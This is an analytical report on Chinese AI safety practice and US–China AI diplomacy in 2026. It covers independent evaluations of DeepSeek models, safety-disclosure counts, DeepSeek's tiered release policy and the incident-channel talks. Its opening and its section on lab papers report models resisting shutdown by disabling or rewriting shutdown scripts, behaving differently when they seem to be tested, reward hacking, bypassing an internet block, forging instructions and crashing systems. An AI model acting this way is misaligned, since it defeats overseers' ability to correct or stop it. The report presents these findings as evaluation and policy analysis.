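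DeepSeek's models underwent two outside evaluations in autumn 2026. In one, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, ran 34 tests on V4.1 Flash without money or special access from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier versions in several tests. But when warned that a shutdown was coming, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%.

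The difference between the two figures suggests that the model was trying to finish its task and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. A system that valued its own survival would probably have resisted more often after the instruction. This is close to the behaviour TC260 described that September. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

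DeepSeek paid for the other evaluation, which covered the August version of its larger V4 Pro model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI found that the model had only a limited ability to self-replicate or deceive its makers, and that its safety had improved greatly since the April version, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* ("DeepSeek commissions an evaluation from an outside consultancy").

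However, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters on DeepSeek's servers, and in 12% with them. The higher figure matters more for an open-weight model, because downloaded copies run without those filters. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) also reports that people can bypass the safeguards.

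Other developers have also begun to bring in outsiders. Tencent had Fangcun and an Israeli-American company called Alice review its Hy4 model, and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) worked with Concordia AI in September. Paying for a test that might embarrass the company is better evidence of concern than signing a letter. But Concordia AI published its assessment of DeepSeek's model three months after DeepSeek released that version, too late to affect the release decision.

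Much of the favourable evidence on Chinese practice also involves Concordia AI, which counts the papers, co-wrote the Shanghai framework, runs the monitoring platform and assesses models for a fee. Its work looks careful, and it publishes unfavourable findings too. Still, its figures and DeepSeek's new policy are not really independent signs of progress.

### What companies disclose

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, tried to measure how much of this testing outsiders can see. In October 2026 it reported on 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found model-specific safety results for 31 of the models, or 3.6%. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis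 found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no result that SemiAnalysis counted.

According to the news site Arab48, the researchers sorted the releases into 741 product models and 116 research models, and searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They accepted a number or a substantive finding about, for example, harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities, but not a general claim that a company had trained its model to be safe.

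SemiAnalysis also did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes. If a company tested its largest model and released five smaller versions on the same day, it would count one disclosure in six releases. This fairly measures what a user of a particular model can check, but it makes companies that release many small models look worse. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety.

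No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding holds however small models are counted. Concordia AI's later report on V4 Pro covers all three risks, but it came from an outside evaluator after the model's release.

A company that publishes no safety results may still have run tests. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the company for releasing its v3.2 model without mentioning any safety evaluation. It said that skipping one would be extremely irresponsible, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without disclosing them. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had run unpublished tests of this kind by September 2025, but nobody outside the company knows whether v3.2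 went through them.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports with some of their major models, so they almost certainly disclose more about their flagships. But counting every model American companies have released since 2021, including small and experimental ones, might also produce a low percentage.

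Chinese companies have several reasons to say little about the risks of their AI. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, told the South China Morning Post that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money. According to DIGITIMES, experts think official vigilance about AI's dangers makes companies in China discreet, because they don't want to damage confidence in their products. If the experts are right, greater official concern could make companies publish less.

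Government rules also limit what a willing company can publish. Zhipu set up a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said the list included only flaws already public. According to Colville, the list later disappeared from the company's website, where Zhipu now says that future findings will go through state databases. Since 2025, companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but need not tell the public. When Hugging Face was attacked, it told the public before OpenAI gave its own account. Colville doubts that a Chinese victim or developer would be as forthcoming.

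The best public evidence of what goes wrong inside Chinese labs is in their technical papers. Colville reviewed the 2026 papers and found that all the labs struggle with reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. DeepSeek disclosed the most. It reported that its model had got round a block on internet access to look for answers, tried to forge official instructions and crashed internal systems. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training. MiniMax discussed cheating on mathematical proofs but did not say whether its agents had tried to leave their test environments. None of the papers describes a model breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming another company.

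Even so, the papers show that Chinese labs have already seen milder versions of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, contrary to what Eric Xu of Huawei suggested.

State testers know more than they publish. In July 2025 CAICT released a safety assessment of 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI (2026). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Jeffrey Ding had earlier concluded that CAICT's tests now covered little more than hallucination. After finding these results, he wrote that he had been wrong.

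### From Seoul to DeepSeek's release policy

Zhipu was the first well-known Chinese developer to make an international safety promise. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Signatories were supposed to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crossed them, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary. By early 2025 three Chinese companies had signed.

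On 24 December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, endorsed domestic safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that works closely with CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, be more transparent and study frontier safety. CAICT asked them for details by March 2025 and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk policies as examples.

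Concordia AI called the Chinese pledge the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety, but noted that the Seoul text put more weight on thresholds. A company could keep every promise in the Chinese pledge without saying which test result would make it hold back a model. Judging by SemiAnalysis's count, the promise of transparency has had a modest effect. Zhipu did somewhat better than most. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* credited it with sharing more about how it assesses risk, though the reviewers thought that companies in general still disclosed too little.

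Companies began to change the releases themselves in 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot curbed the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi models, according to Concordia AI. Alibaba and Tencent also released advanced models with reduced offensive abilities, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Weakening the ability makes more sense for an open-weight model than filtering its answers, because the download does not include the filter. But it also makes the model less useful to customers who defend networks, since they want a model that understands attacks.

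DeepSeek went furthest on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risk. The company will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore still face restrictions if it is unusually good at hacking.

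| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
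| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No release unless a documented analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines, and the ethics committee approves |

DeepSeek promises to decide separately whether to offer a model on its own servers and whether to let people download it. It also promises to keep its safety testers independent of the teams that manage releases, and to state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish.

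These commitments are much more specific than the 2024 pledge. In July the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had reportedly told investors that even its most powerful models would be open, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026) ("Has DeepSeek changed its mind about being open?"). The new policy makes that promise conditional.

The main weakness is that the tiers are relative. If Moonshot published a model that was better at hacking than any other open one, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker model under standard procedures, however dangerous it was, because the stronger one would already be available. That is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding the second model would protect few people. But if every lab used the same rule, each release would make the next one easier. The second tier is supposed to interrupt this process, and whether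 it does will depend on the company's own ethics committee.

The red lines depend on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell whether the company has followed its policy.

DeepSeek's motives may be mixed. The four risk areas and the term "systemic risk" match the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the company may want to reassure European customers. A safety reason for withholding the weights would also be convenient if it hoped to charge for its best model. The timing fits the view that Chinese labs adopt safety measures as they catch up, because a rule about models at the global frontier matters little to a company far behind it. According to ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* ("DeepSeek releases a document on controlling the risks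 of open-source AI"), the company's own explanation is that models have become much more capable and that research increasingly suggests they could cause systemic harm.

### How long the weights will stay open

Open-weight models have benefited Beijing in ways that make restricting them unattractive. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Chinese models have spread to such countries despite American export controls and blacklists. DeepSeek says open release also speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect a model's behaviour and allows defenders to run it on their own machines.

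Nobody can repair or recall downloaded copies of a model, and this argument for restrictions became stronger as the models improved. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) concluded that limits might now be necessary. Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reports that policy analysts had warned earlier in July, after Zhipu's GLM-5.2 narrowed the gap, that a change in regulation might be near.

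The slogan Xi used in his Shanghai speech on 17 July, 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), does not commit China to publishing the weights of every model. It dates back to the AI plan of 2017 and covers many kinds of sharing, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*. The speech still seemed to favour openness, and two days later Alibaba announced that its next model, Qwen-3.8, would be open, although Qwen-3.7 had been closed.

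Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's call for risk awareness and control came directly after his call for openness. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, and Webster thinks they have not yet decided how to balance the two for open models. The state planning agency has already tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models.

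The export controls proposed in October gave the government another option. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, above the two trillion at which a frontier model would need a licence. Concordia AI nevertheless concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply but does not intend to do so now.

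A complete ban therefore looks unlikely without a serious incident. Conditional release is more plausible. Most models would stay open, and a few of the most capable would be available only through their developers' servers. DeepSeek's policy already works this way. If regulators copied it, they would need absolute limits as well as relative ones, because the government is responsible for the combined risk from all the labs.

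### Why independent groups have so little money

AI companies and the state do most of the safety work in China because few others can pay for it. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, whereas the rules on charities leave independent Chinese groups with almost nothing.

The 2016 Charity Law clarified how charities could operate and offered tax incentives, but it also put their work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, while American ones received $557 billion. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, whereas individuals gave two-thirds of the American total. Chinese donors also favour causes the government already approves of. Health and education received more than 60% of the money, and 70% of the largest philanthropists gave to education. Western safety groups typically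 get their early support from individual donors who have become worried about superintelligence, and the Chinese system produces few such donors.

Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap. Another law from 2016 requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. In the years after the law, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing would probably refuse large foreign donations for safety work even if it fully accepted that advanced AI was dangerous.

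State-backed bodies such as CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory do some safety research, but none works mainly on safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme and a new safety platform called Shu'an (书安), but it also builds its own InternLM models. Safety staff at these institutions compete for funding with everyone else there. Young researchers interested in safety can look for one of the few jobs or an underfunded doctorate, and many treat the subject as a hobby.

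The arrangement also affects which questions people study. In the West, small non-profits worked on loss of control for years while governments and most companies ignored it. A Chinese researcher in a state body would find it harder to spend years on an idea that officials did not yet consider important, so China may be slower to notice dangers that nobody abroad has described.

Some Chinese groups now try to support themselves by selling safety services to developers. An evaluator that depends on these fees has reason not to upset potential clients, although Concordia AI did publish an unflattering result about DeepSeek. China has few donors who could pay for the same tests instead.

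## Talks with the United States and other governments

On 10 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected American and Chinese officials to compare their methods of testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they do, Chinese officials will have to show what their testers can measure or admit how little they measure, which is much more than most of China's AI diplomacy has required since 2023.

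### Bletchley and the value of a signature

In November 2023 China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The next day a smaller group of governments agreed with leading AI companies to test new models before and after release. China was not in that group, but the British hosts had limited the session to a few participants, so its absence is not evidence of reluctance. China's choice was clearer in May 2024, when it took part in the follow-up summit in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

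Attending a summit is weak evidence of concern because a government that cared only about its standing would go too. Suppose a worried government would attend 95% of the time and an unworried one 90%. An observer who began at even odds and then saw China attend would be only 51% sure that it was worried. If a worried government would tell a rival about a dangerous failure of one of its own models 40% of the time, and an unworried one 5%, a single such report would make the same observer 89% sure.

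Silence is weaker evidence than a report would be. With these invented numbers, if no report came after such a failure, the observer's estimate of the probability that the government is worried would fall only to about 39%, because most worried governments would keep quiet too.

### Geneva and the promise on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. McGuire's charge that Chinese negotiators pursued access to chips rather than discussion of shared risks is based mainly on this meeting. The Chinese account supports part of the charge, since Beijing announced afterwards that its side had taken a stern position on American restrictions.

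McGuire's contrast between American experts and Chinese diplomats oversimplifies the Chinese delegation. A foreign ministry official led it, but the ministry's account also listed people from the CAC, the science and industry ministries and the state planning agency. Those agencies would have to carry out any safety measure in China, though the people they sent may not have been ones who test models. The Americans had complaints too, and told reporters that they had raised China's misuse of AI. The two sides did not hold a second round of talks before Joe Biden left office.

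In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"), a Czech report, describes this commitment as a forerunner of the 2026 talks.

China gave up little by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Nobody had shown that it planned to let a machine launch missiles, neither side can check the other's command systems, and the United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022. But the promise addresses a risk that would undoubtedly be catastrophic, and both governments included it in their own published accounts, so a Chinese general who wanted to automate a nuclear launch would now have to contradict Xi.

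### China's own forum

At WAIC on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, which developed Xi's 2023 initiative into 13 points. Under the point on safety/security, countries would assess risks, build testing systems and share information about threats and emergencies. Much of the rest is about computing infrastructure, data, open-source AI, common standards and help for developing countries.

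Li's proposal would raise China's standing whether or not he worries about catastrophe. It also responds to a real grievance, since other governments had left China out of some of the most useful technical work. In November 2024, the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes with nine other members, not including China. China had no such institute until the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared three months later.

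A Chinese-led forum would be a poor substitute for that network. At WAIC in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These countries have good reason to want computing power and training from China, but few have a lab whose models could escape control.

China has also made written commitments with individual Western governments. In 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, and his Dutch counterpart issued a joint statement supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI, Taiwan's *United Daily News* reports. They agreed on the text despite their governments' dispute over chips, in which the Netherlands refuses to let the Dutch company ASML sell China its newest chipmaking machines. But the statement named no specific weapons or limits. China had also been more willing to support general language in the past.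 It endorsed a call for responsible military AI at The Hague in 2023 but declined to endorse a more detailed blueprint in Seoul the next year.

### The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Written record on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Mostly deals for workers, farmers and industry | A formal government dialogue on AI governance | Separate statements; dates for the talks still open in July |
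| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November, and a channel for incidents | The same dialogue and channel, under the name "artificial intelligence" | Matching items in two separate documents; no joint agreement |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and people involved in all military decisions | More cooperation, fewer security risks, and AI under human control | A Chinese account; a declaration with Russia that leaves out AI |

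AI safety returned to the agenda largely because of Mythos. Just before the Beijing summit, Gewirtz recalled on ChinaTalk that senior Trump administration officials had mocked AI safety until Anthropic briefed the government on what the system could do. Sheehan thought at the time that Washington, not Beijing, was pushing the subject. If so, China may have agreed to talk in May without being worried about AI safety.

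Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that the Americans emphasized deals and the Chinese a doctrine. The title of the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), supports this. Days after the summit, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI governance. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

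The dialogue began with a meeting in New York on 20 September, part of a round of trade talks. There, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed warning each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

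After the Washington summit, both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session in November. They differed mainly over terminology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" and wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but continued to use its own.

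Both governments told their own publics about the dialogue and the channel, so neither can easily deny having agreed to them. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify a call. A government could therefore conceal an embarrassing accident without breaking any promise.

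The accounts of the Shenzhen talks are less consistent. Trump said on 19 November that he and Xi both favoured safety measures "at least on a minimal basis". When asked what these measures would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech iDNES.cz report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day he told journalists that they had agreed to create some joint guardrails, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports. This was still a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

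Bessent described a more specific understanding on CNBC. He said both presidents accept that people must have a part in every military decision involving AI, and that AI must not carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi's proposal that the two countries prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention armed forces.

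VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that only the American side has described the military understanding and that no written statement from the talks contains it. Beijing published the nuclear promise in 2024, so its silence this time suggests that it had not accepted so broad a limit, or at least not Bessent's wording. A broad limit might hinder China's military plans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Bessent did not say whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

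The only joint text from Shenzhen, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. It promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI, although Vladimir Putin said all three presidents agreed on the need to watch some uses of AI. The White House had not published its own account of the Trump–Xi meeting a day after it took place, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

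### Whether the dialogue has met

The number of sessions is uncertain. The Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News* counts the September meeting in New York as the first, and reports that the two sides had set the next for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade negotiators. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, however, reports that the US administration planned "inaugural" talks in November.

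No report had appeared by early December that this session took place, or that either side had called it off. Other American and Chinese officials met that month and publicized it:

- A group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2–3 November, and one on dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai on 18–20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).
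- The new Board of Trade met on 13 November, according to Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
- The board's farm group met in Beijing on 23–24 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced this the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

The AI officials may have met quietly, or postponed their session until around the fourth Trump–Xi meeting, due in December. A delay of a few weeks would mean little in itself. But if the officials have met only once, as part of a trade round before the governments had formally announced the dialogue, their talks have produced almost no evidence of whether either side is sincere.

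### Chips and the charge of bad faith

On 16 November the US Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Three days later, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI and did not mention chips. This counts against McGuire's charge that Beijing mainly wanted chips. If that were so, Beijing should have lost interest in the dialogue when Washington tightened its controls. But a promise of cooperation is easy to make, and a cancelled session on 27 November would support his charge.

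China has also turned down some of the chips it could get. Gewirtz said in May that Chinese regulators were forbidding labs to buy from Nvidia because they feared depending on an American supplier. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China could then buy with a licence. But Nvidia makes better chips, and the Chinese government could refuse the H200 to help its own industry while still hoping to get them.

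McGuire's charge is more persuasive as a claim about export controls in general. Fudan University's centre for AI governance began its analysis of the May summit with chips and export controls. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", and that Xi's warmth towards Trump served this purpose. Talks on AI could also serve it, even if no one asks for chips during them.

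However, Washington has done as much as Beijing to mix the two subjects. Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States, and his department helped write the November restrictions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He Lifeng likewise handles both trade and AI for China. The same two men negotiate over tariffs, chips and runaway agents, so they are unlikely to keep the subjects apart.

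A *China Daily* editorial of 12 November accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. On 17 November Guo Jiakun called the export controls "economic coercion", according to the *Global Times* article "China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks".

The two American policies are compatible. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 while Western countries were restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc, and it made both sides safer. The Chinese complaint is more convincing as an explanation of why Chinese officials would hesitate to share bad news. If they told Washington that a Chinese model had shown a dangerous new ability, the Americans might use the report to justify more controls.

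It is hard to judge China by its diplomacy mainly because neither government wants to slow down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Beijing has not confirmed his account of its position, but it had dismissed the American executives' call for a slowdown days before he wrote. As long as Washington is not offering a shared limit on frontier AI, nobody can tell whether China would accept one.

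McGuire now sees some value in talks. At a panel discussion after the September summit, he said its modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, but that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### Acts that would be stronger evidence

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the incident channel would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the United States or China. Australia has already reported a similar case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would reserve the channel for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

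Beijing would lose nothing by warning about an American model, and might be pleased to do it. A prompt warning about a Chinese model would be much better evidence of concern, because Beijing would be admitting a failure and perhaps revealing an ability. Beijing would also have to learn of the incident before it could warn anyone. Triolo points out that both governments would need to require companies to report serious incidents domestically, then agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. TC260's emergency guidelines would be a poor basis for this, because they leave out attacks by a company's own model.

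Shared tests would require more of both sides. Sheehan wants working-level talks on how to test for dangerous abilities, partly because Chinese labs do much less of this testing than American labs and their models could harm everyone. He admits that a team that learns to test for an ability may also learn to build it. Many of the specialists he has spoken to think governments could still share fairly general information about their testing methods.

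Open-weight models would make this easier. American and Chinese testers could each download the same Chinese model, run agreed tests and compare results without handing over any company's secrets. The British institute has already tested Kimi K3. If Chinese and foreign testers jointly published a similar finding about a Chinese model, it would be hard to explain as an attempt to gain status or chips.

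The choice of delegates could indicate how interested China is in the talks. CAICT's testers or members of Zhou Bowen's standards group could discuss how a model hides its abilities, whereas a trade negotiator would have to consult experts at home. But a delegation without engineers would not necessarily mean that China was indifferent. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials recommend the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials might keep their best people at home for that reason.

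In a November article for Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. For China, this would mean discussing the tests its filing process leaves out. If China then required its own companies to run those tests, the rule would be stronger evidence than any summit statement, because it would restrain Chinese labs even if the talks with Washington collapsed.
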